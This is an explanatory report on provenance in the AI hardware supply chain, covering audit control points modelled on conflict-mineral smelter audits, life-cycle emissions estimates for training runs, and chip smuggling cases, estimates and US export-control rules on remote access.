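Defenders of the law reply that a disclosure rule could never have ended a war with so many causes. Experts told GAO they would not expect it to do so alone. Armed groups also have other income. At one border crossing with Uganda, M23 collected an average of $27,000 a month by taxing people who carried goods out of the DRC on foot. Defenders would rather judge the law by whether companies know more about their minerals and whether armed groups have lost control of the mines the schemes cover.

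The share of companies that reached at least a preliminary conclusion about where their minerals came from rose from 49 per cent in 2015 to 63 per cent in 2023. A 2020 study compared similar mining communities with and without tracing schemes. Households in communities with schemes reported less interference from undisciplined soldiers and more visits from state mining agents, but did not feel any safer. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that, after companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of tantalum, tin and tungsten mines and more likely in those with an average number of gold mines.

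This result may be compatible with the earlier studies. Buyers' first reaction to the law put miners out of work, but by 2014 tagged ore from some mines could be sold legally. Even if the law did harm at the start, a tracing scheme could later have helped the mines it covered, though not people who lived near gold.

Genuine tags can also be misleading, like the signature on the false training log. In April 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that ITSCI, the most widely used tagging scheme, had let ore from unapproved mines, some of them occupied by armed groups, enter the official supply with tags from approved ones. ITSCI rejected the allegations. UN experts have separately reported that smugglers use tracing schemes' documents to launder ore.

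A scheme that checks for these problems can catch some of them. One organisation that supports tracing in the DRC, Rwanda and Burundi recorded 1,613 alleged incidents in a single year and classed 159 as highly serious. The incidents included paperwork errors, suspected bribery and armed attacks. But inspections are sparse, and government teams visited only about two-thirds of the DRC's small mines from 2017 to 2021. War can also stop a scheme. In December 2023 UN experts reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu. Six months later they reported that M23 and other groups controlled the mineral trade there. Some of the ore went to Rwanda, whose recorded tantalum exports rose by 50 per cent in 2023.

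### Where AI has something like a smelter

Smelter audits depend on four conditions: the good is physical; at some stage, only a few companies handle it; someone can still check its origin when it reaches that stage; and buyers can make those companies cooperate. If the AI supply chain has a stage that meets all four, regulators could copy the method with few changes.

An auditor can check a physical good by comparing what went in with what came out. If a smelter has papers for 100 tonnes of tin but sells 120, at least 20 tonnes came from somewhere else. The same check works at a foundry, the factory that makes chips for designers, because the number of silicon wafers limits the number of chips. It also works for a cloud company's computing time, but not for text or model weights. At two bytes per parameter, the invented model's 200 billion parameters take up 400 gigabytes, which fit on a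 portable drive. Copying them would leave the original file in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing.

The most concentrated candidates for a control point are the leading-edge foundries and advanced packaging plants. TSMC does so much of both kinds of work that auditing it would cover far more of the supply than auditing any one smelter. The large clouds are easier to bypass, because developers can rent from specialist operators or build their own data centres. Only a few developers can carry out a frontier training run, so they are a natural place to check training records. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can modify the model without the developer's involvement. Training data and labelling have no obvious control point, since anyone can crawl the web and labelling firms can subcontract their work.

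Origin can be easier to check for chips than for metal. The rock surrounding tin, tantalum and tungsten ores can help to identify the mine, whereas an accelerator has a serial number from the start. However, smelter auditors trace metal back towards the mine, while export-control officials want to trace chips forward to where they end up. A foundry knows which designer ordered a chip, but it may never learn which data centre bought it. Inspectors can use the foundry's records to count the chips that exist, but they would then have to compare that count with records from further down the chain. A cloud company knows which customer rented which chips, though not necessarily what the customer ran on them. A developer's evidence of origin is whatever records of the training data its staff kept.

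Buyers' leverage is the condition that AI meets least well. Smelters are few enough to inspect, but there are enough of them that AMD can tell a supplier to drop one and use another. Even so, the OECD warns that buyers of minerals often have little influence, partly because a handful of trading companies dominate the market. Nvidia can't threaten to leave TSMC, since no other foundry makes leading-edge chips on that scale. A hospital that rents a model has even less influence over the company that trained it. When a stage has very few companies, auditing them is cheap, but customers struggle to put pressure on them, so governments would probably have to require the audits.

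| Candidate control point | What an auditor could count | How easily buyers could avoid it | Who could make it cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge foundries | Wafers used and chips made | With great difficulty, except in China | Governments, more than customers |
| Advanced packaging | Processors and memory received, modules shipped | With difficulty | Governments, and the largest chip designers to some extent |
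| Large clouds | Accelerators held and hours rented out | By using a smaller operator or their own data centre | Governments, and large customers to some extent |
| Frontier developers | Accelerator-hours used, but not copies of data or weights | By using a published model | Governments, and large customers to some extent |

A foundry or packaging audit is therefore the closest equivalent to a smelter audit, and it would naturally be used to establish how many accelerators exist. That would help compute governance, but it would provide almost no information about the training data or the labellers' pay. Audits at clouds and developers could cover more of what the chips do, but they would rely on records that the audited company creates itself.

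The experience with gold also shows the risk of partial coverage. If governments audited only the three largest clouds, a customer with something to hide could move to a smaller one, just as armed groups appear to have moved from tantalum to gold. Auditors might then find fewer problems every year while the total number stayed the same. To detect this, a government would need to estimate how much computing power lies outside the audited companies, and the foundry's chip count would be the obvious starting point.

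## What life-cycle assessment can measure for AI

A smelter audit can show a chip buyer where metal was refined, but not how much pollution came from mining it or making a chip out of it. Life-cycle assessment (LCA) estimates that pollution, and researchers and companies have applied it to AI chips, training runs and single chatbot replies. Two careful assessments of the same training run can still differ by more than half, so anyone using the results as evidence needs to know how assessors produce them.

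### The four phases

The ISO standards 14040 and 14044 divide an assessment into four phases. In the first, the assessor defines the goal and scope and chooses a functional unit, the amount of useful service against which all environmental burdens are measured. For a training run, *More than Carbon* (Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues, 2025) uses the complete training of one model of a given size, with a given number of GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 in a given place and year. For queries, Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) gives figures per 400-token reply from the company's chatbot. An assessment per accelerator might cover only the manufacture of one chip, or its whole working life.

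The assessor also sets a system boundary, which determines what the assessment includes. A cradle-to-gate boundary ends when the finished product leaves the factory, while a cradle-to-grave boundary also includes use and disposal. For a training run, the assessor must decide whether to include the data-centre building, idle chips and failed experiments.

The second phase is the inventory, a list of everything that crosses the boundary, such as kilowatt-hours of electricity and kilograms of copper. Some entries are primary data, which come from the actual factory or data centre. The rest are secondary data, usually industry averages from a commercial database. The inventory also needs an allocation rule for anything that several products share. An accelerator runs many jobs, so assessors usually give each job a share of the chip's manufacturing burden in proportion to the job's hours on the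 chip.

Impact assessment, the third phase, converts the inventory into common units. It expresses greenhouse gases in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), based on how much each warms the climate, and metals in kilograms of antimony equivalent, based on their scarcity. Falk and colleagues calculated impacts in 16 categories, including water use and several forms of toxicity.

In the last phase, interpretation, the assessor tests how much the results depend on uncertain assumptions. Falk and colleagues assumed that a GPU lasts three years. When they shortened this to one year, the cancer-related toxicity of a training run roughly tripled, because they then attributed three times as much of the chip's manufacturing impact to the run.

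*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attributional assessments, which divide up the burdens of an existing product, from consequential ones, which predict what would change if the product came onto the market. Most published AI footprints are attributional, so they don't show how much less pollution there would have been if nobody had trained the model.

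### Published footprints

Sasha Luccioni and colleagues made an early and unusually complete estimate for BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters that researchers trained in France in 2022. The training run used 433 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Luccioni's team estimated that this electricity produced 24.7 tonnes of CO₂e and that the run's share of emissions from manufacturing the GPUs was 3.64 tonnes. Citing the same work, Tubaro (2025) reports in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* that emissions almost double if the estimate also includes what the data centre does before and after training.

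Falk and colleagues recalculated the two figures for the GPUs and got 38.9 and 5.8 tonnes. They used nearly the same footprint per GPU (141 kilograms instead of 150), but their electricity factor included grid losses and imported power, and they assumed three years of constant use, where Luccioni's team had assumed six years at 85 per cent.

Falk and colleagues took apart broken A100 cards from cloud providers, measured the silicon and analysed which elements the components contained. They estimated that making one card emits 127.6 kilograms of CO₂e, excluding transport to the data centre and disposal. When they applied their results to the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, they found that electricity accounted for about 97 per cent of the climate impact, while manufacturing accounted for 94.5 per cent of the cancer-related toxicity, mostly because of copper in the heatsink. The totals rest on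 an unofficial estimate of 57 million GPU-hours, but the percentages don't depend on the length of the run because every GPU-hour has the same mix of impacts.

Google has much better data on its own hardware. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) assessed five of the company's TPUs over a six-year life. Embodied emissions, which cover everything except operation, ranged from 386 to 1,101 kilograms per chip, including a share of the host server and the data-centre building. The TPU v5p had the highest figure. Its electricity emits another 11.5 tonnes over six years if Google uses the average for the grids it draws on, or 4.3 tonnes if it takes credit for the clean power it buys.

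That credit is a book-and-claim calculation, which can match a data centre's consumption with clean power generated on a distant grid at another time of year. Schneider and colleagues also tried a stricter method that matches supply and demand locally and by the hour. Google's average for 2023 was 366 grams per kilowatt-hour without any credit, 212 with hourly matching and 135 with the usual credit.

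One company's figures for hardware emissions can legitimately differ because the accounting methods differ. With credit for clean power, manufacturing made up about 25 per cent of the TPUs' life-cycle emissions, but hardware manufacturing made up about 32 per cent of Google's corporate emissions in 2023. The corporate accounts include consumer devices and count all of a machine's manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase, whereas the life-cycle assessment spreads them over six years.

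NVIDIA has published cradle-to-gate carbon footprints for two boards that hold eight GPUs each. Its *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms of CO₂e per board, or 164 per GPU. For the newer B200 board, NVIDIA gives 2,274 kilograms, or 284 per GPU.

Mistral AI's main figure for its model Large 2, 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e and 281,000 cubic metres of water, combines training with 18 months of use, so a buyer can't tell how much came from training. Each 400-token reply adds 1.14 grams of CO₂e and 45 millilitres of water. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) puts the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours and 0.03 grams of CO₂e.

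Google's figure is nearly 40 times lower than Mistral's, but its model isn't necessarily 40 times cleaner. The replies may differ in length, and Google took credit for clean power while Mistral used local grid averages. At Google's 2023 grid average, 0.24 watt-hours would emit about 0.09 grams, three times the published figure.

More detailed assessments of smaller models appeared in 2026. Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré (2026), in *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model*, estimated that pre-training a French model with 7 billion parameters produced 21.1 tonnes of CO₂e. They used metered electricity data for the supercomputer and included the manufacture of its servers, storage, power equipment and cooling system. Manufacturing and coolant leaks made up 46 per cent of the supercomputer's footprint, a high share because French electricity is low in carbon.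 The model's developers had earlier reported 12.85 tonnes in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025). Their figure was lower because they counted 500,000 GPU-hours instead of 574,564 and used 25.7 grams of CO₂e per GPU-hour instead of 36.7.

López-Rauhut and colleagues obtained logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a speech model, from its developer, the French laboratory Kyutai. The whole project used about 3 million GPU-hours and emitted 319 tonnes of CO₂e. Training the final versions took less than 4 per cent of the computing time, while debugging and failed runs took almost 14 per cent. Most of the rest went on design and tuning.

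The table shows which inputs each team measured or got from the manufacturer, and which it had to model.

| Assessment | Measured or first-party data | Modelled or database data |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, by Luccioni and colleagues | GPU-hours | Manufacture of servers and GPUs |
| A100, by Falk and colleagues | Size and chemical composition of components | Chip fabrication, power draw, GPT-4's GPU-hours |
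| TPUs, by Schneider and colleagues | Electricity, chip sizes, manufacturing yields, parts lists | Wafer processing, emissions from most materials |
| H100 and B200 boards, by NVIDIA | Supplier data for components that make up over 90 per cent of the weight | Emissions from chip fabrication, materials and transport |
| Large 2, by Mistral AI | Not itemised in the published summary | GPU manufacture |
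| Lucie 7B, by Léobet and colleagues | Electricity, GPU-hours | Manufacture of servers, storage and cooling |
| Moshi, by López-Rauhut and colleagues | Logs of training runs | Power draw, hardware manufacture |

### Dividing the burden of the invented model

The developer of the invented model reserved 10,000 accelerators for 90 days. At one kilowatt each, the maximum for a B200, they use 21.6 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling or the rest of the server. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of CO₂ per kilowatt-hour, that electricity produces 8,640 tonnes of CO₂. If the developer has contracts for clean power and uses a contract-based factor of 0.05, it can report 1,080 tonnes for the same electricity. An inspector checking the size of the run would therefore do better to ask for the kilowatt-hours than for the emissions.

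The next step is to add the run's share of making the chips:

manufacturing share = number of accelerators × footprint of each × time reserved ÷ working life

Ninety days is 4.9 per cent of a five-year life. At NVIDIA's figure of 284 kilograms per GPU, that share is 140 tonnes, and the chips' other jobs account for the rest. Those 140 tonnes add less than 2 per cent to the grid-based figure but 13 per cent to the contract-based one.

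Other published assumptions give different results. Léobet and colleagues spread the manufacturing footprint of computing hardware over ten years, which would reduce the share to 70 tonnes. López-Rauhut and colleagues assume the hardware lasts four years and is busy 60 per cent of the time, and they allocate its manufacturing footprint only to the busy hours, which would give 292 tonnes. Changing what the footprint includes has an even larger effect. Google's figure of 1,101 kilograms for a TPU v5p includes the server and the building, and using it with the original five-year life would give 543 tonnes, although the TPU is a different chip.

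Failed experiments can matter more than any of this. So far the calculation covers one successful run, with a grid-based total of 8,780 tonnes. López-Rauhut and colleagues compare Moshi with OLMo, a family of open language models from the American institute Allen AI. Final runs accounted for two-thirds of the impact of an earlier OLMo project and 18 per cent of the compute for the latest OLMo generation. If the invented developer's final run was also 18 per cent of its project, and the experiments used similar chips and power, the total would be about 48,800 tonnes. If the share was under 4 per cent, as it was for Moshi, the total would exceed 219,000 tonnes. Moshi is probably an extreme case, because a new laboratory built an unusual kind of model from scratch.

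The developer could fairly object that its next model will also benefit from the experiments. If it assigned half of them to that model, the total for this one would fall from 48,800 to about 28,800 tonnes. ISO 14044 ranks a physical basis for allocation, such as hours of use, above an economic one, such as revenue. But hours of use can't be used to determine how much of an experiment to assign to the next model.

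The developer might instead divide the training emissions among users' replies. Suppose it sells 50 trillion tokens of answers in a year, or 125 billion replies of 400 tokens each. Each reply would then account for 0.07 grams of CO₂e from the final run, or 0.39 grams if all the experiments are included. If the developer withdrew the model after a month, these figures would be 12 times as high. The true share is unknown until the developer withdraws the model, so any figure published earlier depends on a sales forecast. The developer must also avoid counting the training run twice, once for the model and again for the replies.

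### A typical chip and a particular one

NVIDIA's 2,274 kilograms is an estimate for any B200 board. A board sent to a data centre in Texas has the same cradle-to-gate footprint as one smuggled to a country under export controls, even if the tin in one of them came from a mine controlled by an armed group. An LCA gives a quantity for a typical product, so it can't establish where a particular chip came from or who has held it.

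Life-cycle assessment can still improve provenance records, for example through its practice of stating the boundary of what was measured. A developer that reports 21.6 million accelerator-hours may or may not have included its experiments, and a regulator can't compare two developers' totals without knowing whether each total includes them.

Assessors also grade their data, commonly by scoring each input from 1 to 5 for reliability, completeness, age, place and technology. *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026) estimates the emissions from making each square centimetre of a GPU's processor by adapting data on Intel processors made in Ireland in 2016 and 2017 with an older, coarser process. As evidence about an H100, this input would score poorly on age, place and technology. The keeper of a provenance record could grade entries the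 same way, for instance by ranking a delivery note signed by both parties above a supplier's answer to a questionnaire.

A reviewed product declaration is a manufacturer's statement of a product's footprint that an outside expert has checked against a published standard. NVIDIA's summaries nearly meet this definition. The consultancy WSP did the calculations, and NVIDIA (2025) reports that a third party verified them under ISO 14067, the standard for carbon footprints. This is better evidence than a company's unsupported claim, but NVIDIA doesn't name the reviewer in the summaries, and readers can't repeat the calculation because the suppliers' data are private.

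Digital product passports could link such a declaration to a particular item. A passport is an electronic record that a buyer or inspector can open by scanning a code on the product. The European Union's batteries regulation requires one for each electric-vehicle battery and each larger industrial battery. Under the EU's broader ecodesign regulation, the European Commission decides for each product group whether a passport covers a model, a batch or a single item. A passport for a model of accelerator could contain little more than NVIDIA's declaration. A passport for each individual accelerator could add its serial number, factory, repairs and owners, though someone would still have to check those entries.

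### What chip plants keep secret

The weakest data come from the plants that make processors and memory. Morand and colleagues estimate that making an H100 emits 225 kilograms of CO₂e, while NVIDIA estimates 164. The gap is even larger for memory alone, which they put at 176 kilograms and NVIDIA at 68, but their figures for the other parts are lower than NVIDIA's. Outsiders can't tell which estimate is better without production data from the memory makers. Falk and colleagues found a similar problem with the A100, where switching to another database for the processor and memory changed the estimated climate impact of those parts by about 50 per cent.

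NVIDIA's supplier data cover over 90 per cent of the B200 board by weight, but they may cover a smaller share of its footprint. Memory and other integrated circuits cause 77 per cent of the footprint but probably make up much less of the weight, since the board also carries heavy metal parts for cooling. NVIDIA and Google both estimated emissions from chip fabrication with a model from imec, a Belgian research centre. The model represents a typical plant, and Google adjusted it for its own chips. Because both companies relied on the same model, agreement between their results would be only weak evidence that either is right.

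Companies also withhold details that outsiders would need to make their own estimates. Morand and colleagues left out Nvidia's B200 and B300 because they could not find the size of the silicon dies. Falk and colleagues could publish their measurements of the A100, but a licence prevented them from disclosing some of the database values behind their results. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that production data from the semiconductor industry are often confidential and inconsistent. It cites a 2020 study in which 33 per cent of the chemical products at surveyed workplaces contained at least one trade-secret ingredient. Without knowing what such an ingredient is, assessors can't calculate its toxicity and the people who work with it can't judge their own risk.

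Experts at a 2025 workshop held by Arnez-Jordan and colleagues proposed a standard emissions label for chips. The EU's AI Act already covers a later part of the footprint by requiring providers of general-purpose models to document their energy use, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A developer could comply fully with this requirement and still know very little about how its chips were made.

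A label is possible even if chip designs stay secret. Schneider and colleagues kept the die sizes of three TPUs confidential but published the manufacturing emissions they calculated from them. They point out that such totals don't inherently reveal a design. A chip plant could give its gas, chemical and electricity records to an independent reviewer, who would publish only the emissions per wafer. As with foundry audits, a government would probably have to require this.

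## Following chips from the foundry to the data centre

An Nvidia B200 accelerator begins as two pieces of silicon on a wafer at TSMC, which can identify them only by the wafer's batch and their position on the wafer. Packaging joins the two pieces in one module, which gets a serial number that software can read. A server maker such as Supermicro then mounts eight modules in one machine, which has its own serial number on a label. To follow the chip, an investigator needs the tables that connect wafer to module and module to server, which are kept by different companies.

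These early handovers leave good records because payments depend on them. A packager that received 10,000 pairs of processors and delivered 9,000 modules has to account for the difference, usually with test results for the rejects. Nvidia may never handle the chips, but it can compare its purchase orders with the foundry's and packager's delivery notes.

The records become less complete once the server leaves the factory. Its maker may sell it to a distributor, who sells it to a reseller, who sells it to a data centre. Each sale produces an invoice and a packing list, which may name the server but not the chips inside it. If the server crosses a border, the exporter normally files a declaration that names the buyer and includes a licence number if the sale needs one, and the importer files another in the destination country. A sale between two companies in the same country may be recorded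 only in their private paperwork.

The data centre records the server in its asset register, and its software can read each module's serial number. The cloud tenant at the end of the chain receives no hardware, so the evidence of what the tenant used is a contract, a bill and, if the operator keeps them, logs of which chips ran which jobs.

### Where the trail has broken

The best-known American prosecution concerns the part of the supply chain between the server maker and the data centre. Prosecutors in New York filed the indictment on 17 March 2026, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). They charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to break export-control law.

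eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang told executives at a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers that Supermicro could not legally sell to China without a licence. The servers went to Supermicro's site in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors put a figure on the diversion for only three weeks of that period, in April and May 2025, when they say about $510 million worth went to China.

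Company-1 ordered and received the servers, so the invoices up to that point could all have been genuine. The trail broke after delivery. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that, according to the Justice Department, surveillance video showed workers using hair dryers to move labels from real servers to dummies. An inspector who read only the labels would have found nothing missing.

Federal agents arrested Liaw and Sun in March 2026, while Chang remained a fugitive. The charges are allegations, and Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) points out that the company is not a defendant. Fortune (2026) reported that the indictment does not name Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, either.

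A smaller case has produced a conviction. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which broke up a network that had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia GPUs, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. Hao Global, a Texas company in the network, pleaded guilty. Based on the plea deal, *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, counts 1,776 H100s as having reached China. That is far fewer than $160 million would buy, but the Justice Department's total included attempted exports. Epoch AI also lists the Janford Realtor case, in which prosecutors allege the diversion of 400 older A100s.

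Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, came under suspicion partly because two counts of its chips did not match. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia's own survey of its sites found equipment equal to about 86,000. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of passing chips on. The gap of about 50,000 justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling, because some chips may have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not survey.

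### Estimating the chips nobody found

*AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study by the think tank IAPS, described smuggling as limited but capable of growing. In written testimony to a House of Representatives committee in 2025, Gregory Allen cited industry sources who said that large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took about 466,000 AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1,086,000. Their combined computing capacity would be about 660,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the capacity of that many H100s, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Another estimate, which draws on work by the newsletter ChinaTalk, is 452,000. That figure is also in H100-equivalents, so it implies fewer chips than Epoch AI's estimate.

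Epoch AI estimated the total from both ends of the smuggling route. At the export end, it added up the alleged diversions, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Allegations involving Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of that computing capacity. Epoch AI then subtracted for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and divided the result by the share of smuggling that comes to light.

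Investigators and journalists find an unknown share of all smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 25 per cent, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It gives the range as 10 to 80 per cent in its main text and 10 to 60 per cent in a note. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, the total smuggled would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25 per cent, 1.5 million at 10 per cent and under 190,000 at 80 per cent.

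At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then raised the result to allow for companies that smuggle chips without using a dealer. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the other method.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method's upper limit is roughly ten times its lower one and both draw on some of the same press investigations. Epoch AI combined them by averaging random draws from each, which narrows the final range. That narrowing is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely unrelated.

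The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It describes the result as an extrapolation from known cases. On that estimate, smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the computing capacity for training that China acquired that year. Epoch AI's figure for 2024 is similar, at 169,000 chips, but it is not independent confirmation because its dealer calculation reuses part of the CNAS model.

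The court cases and press investigations make smuggling on the scale of tens of thousands of chips very plausible. The figure of 466,000 is much closer to an informed guess. Even Epoch AI's lower limit is enough chips to fill the invented developer's 10,000-chip cluster 21 times.

### The presumption at the foundry

Smugglers divert chips that a legitimate designer ordered. A company under export controls can also try to get its own chips made by having another firm place the order. In 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor in an AI product from Huawei, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

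The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry or packager must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre accelerator unless it has evidence to the contrary. An approved designer can supply that evidence in its own statement. For other designers, the original rule allowed the foundry or an approved packager to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, compared with 208 billion in a B200.

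The transistor count is good evidence because the foundry can estimate it from the design files and the size of the silicon, without relying on the customer's description of the product. Packagers also have to check the count, since a designer could order several small chips and have them joined elsewhere.

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule gives designers that BIS has neither approved nor authorised fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. These rules don't help trace a B200 that Nvidia ordered properly and someone else diverted.

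### Licences, renters and ultimate owners

The November rule is more useful for tracing the later part of the trail. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Sales to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt, but the exporter must report them, monthly according to Stan. BIS therefore gets either a licence application or a report for each covered shipment to these countries.

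The rule also covers renting chips remotely. Previously, a Chinese company that could not buy a B200 could use one over the internet, and neither Epoch AI nor CNAS counted such chips as smuggled. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that its export regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity through the cloud.

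An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such embargoes, including China. The control applies worldwide. It also covers later resales and changes of use, so a data centre can't avoid it by buying chips for local customers and then renting them to a Chinese firm.

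"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS introduced in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP of a chip = trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers it works on

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, and if a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP is used. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. This fits the conversion in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, which equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. At 15,800 TPP per chip, the threshold is about 760 H100s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 36,000. The threshold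 is therefore about 333 B200s, or 42 eight-GPU servers.

If the hypothetical developer's 10,000 accelerators were B200s, they would exceed the threshold by a factor of 30. A tenant with 333 of them would need more than seven years to complete the same 90-day training run.

To apply the rule, the data centre's operator has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. Suppose a start-up registered in Singapore wants to rent 500 B200s in Malaysia. Singapore's company register lists a Cayman Islands holding company as the start-up's only shareholder, and the holding company's accounts list a parent in Hangzhou. The operator must treat the start-up as a Chinese customer, even though its contract and invoices carry a Singapore address. BIS has required a similar check for chip sales since November 2023, according to its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing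 Items* (2026).

The rule calls for "robust due diligence", including on "direct or indirect ownership or control" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). That means reading the share register and also looking for any person or company that controls the customer through a contract or through a shareholder acting on their behalf. Some registers simply record what companies declare. Owners can also change after the contract begins, and a tenant can sublet its capacity, so a single check at sign-up is weak evidence a year later.

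### Objections to the November rule

Operators may reasonably find the threshold low. Forty-two servers is a small part of a modern AI data centre, and sites that share work and data as a single system count together. A large cloud company could therefore exceed the threshold with a few servers at each of many such sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing power they provide to affected customers. It also identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for public comment, which is open until 19 January 2027.

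Unless linked sites are counted together, a tenant could rent 300 B200s at each of 34 connected sites and have more than the invented developer's whole cluster without any site crossing the threshold. It matters just as much whether the total combines all affected tenants or covers each one separately. Morrison Foerster's summary refers to computing for "companies", while Wiley's refers to "an entity". Fifty Chinese tenants with ten B200s each would put a data centre over the limit on the first reading but not on the second.

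The complaint about past rentals is stronger, because operators who served Chinese tenants before November could cite BIS's own opinions from 2009 and 2014. The rule nevertheless makes what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of those rentals. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Nvidia has warned its customers that they could be sued for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

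The government argues that a company should not be able to remotely access chips it is barred from importing. BIS (2026) describes the rule as aligning the treatment of remote access with existing controls on physical shipments. This is a good argument for regulating future rentals, but it doesn't show that operators should have known earlier rentals were forbidden.

Chip sellers, by contrast, worry that they can't see who will rent the hardware after they sell it. The control applies only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but in US export law knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and a company can't avoid the control by deliberately choosing not to learn the facts. A seller that asks about tenants and records the answers is therefore in a better position than one that never asks.

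The exemption for recommendation systems is a problem for those who want tighter controls. It lets online shops and social media companies keep using the chips to choose which products or videos to show people. But the same chips can train a language model, and the operator may not be able to tell which of these a tenant is doing without examining its work.

### A registry of chips

No office has both the seller's and the buyer's records of every transfer. A chip registry would record each chip's holder and location by serial number, and require the seller and buyer to report every transfer separately. The office in charge could then follow up a shipment that the buyer never confirmed, or a serial number that appeared at two sites. The comparison that raised questions about Megaspeed could become a routine monthly check.

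The registry would have a manageable number of entries. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled, about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power, which implies a total of about 22 million. Britain's vehicle register covers roughly 40 million vehicles. Enrolling the chips that companies already own would be harder, as would persuading foreign resellers to report their customers to a US office. Companies would also worry about leaks, since the registry would show how much computing power each company had.

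A registry would need to include licences as well as locations, because some Nvidia chips can be in China legally. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how the agency reviews applications to export chips such as the H200. The conditions in the Federal Register cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half its US sales and require the recipient to screen for unauthorised remote users. An investigator who found an H200 in Shanghai would have to check whether its export was licensed before calling it smuggled.

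Even a complete registry is only documentation. A buyer that has sent its servers to China can keep reporting that they are in a warehouse in Malaysia. Someone would have to visit the warehouse to find out that the reports were false.

### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors don't need to look at every chip. If 1 per cent of the registered chips are missing, each randomly chosen chip has a 99 per cent chance of being present. The chance that a sample of 300 contains no missing chips is 0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times, or about 4.9 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap:

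chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number inspected)

The sample size hardly depends on the total number of chips, as long as that total is much larger than 300. Inspecting 300 chips works almost equally well for the invented developer's 10,000 chips and for a country's million.

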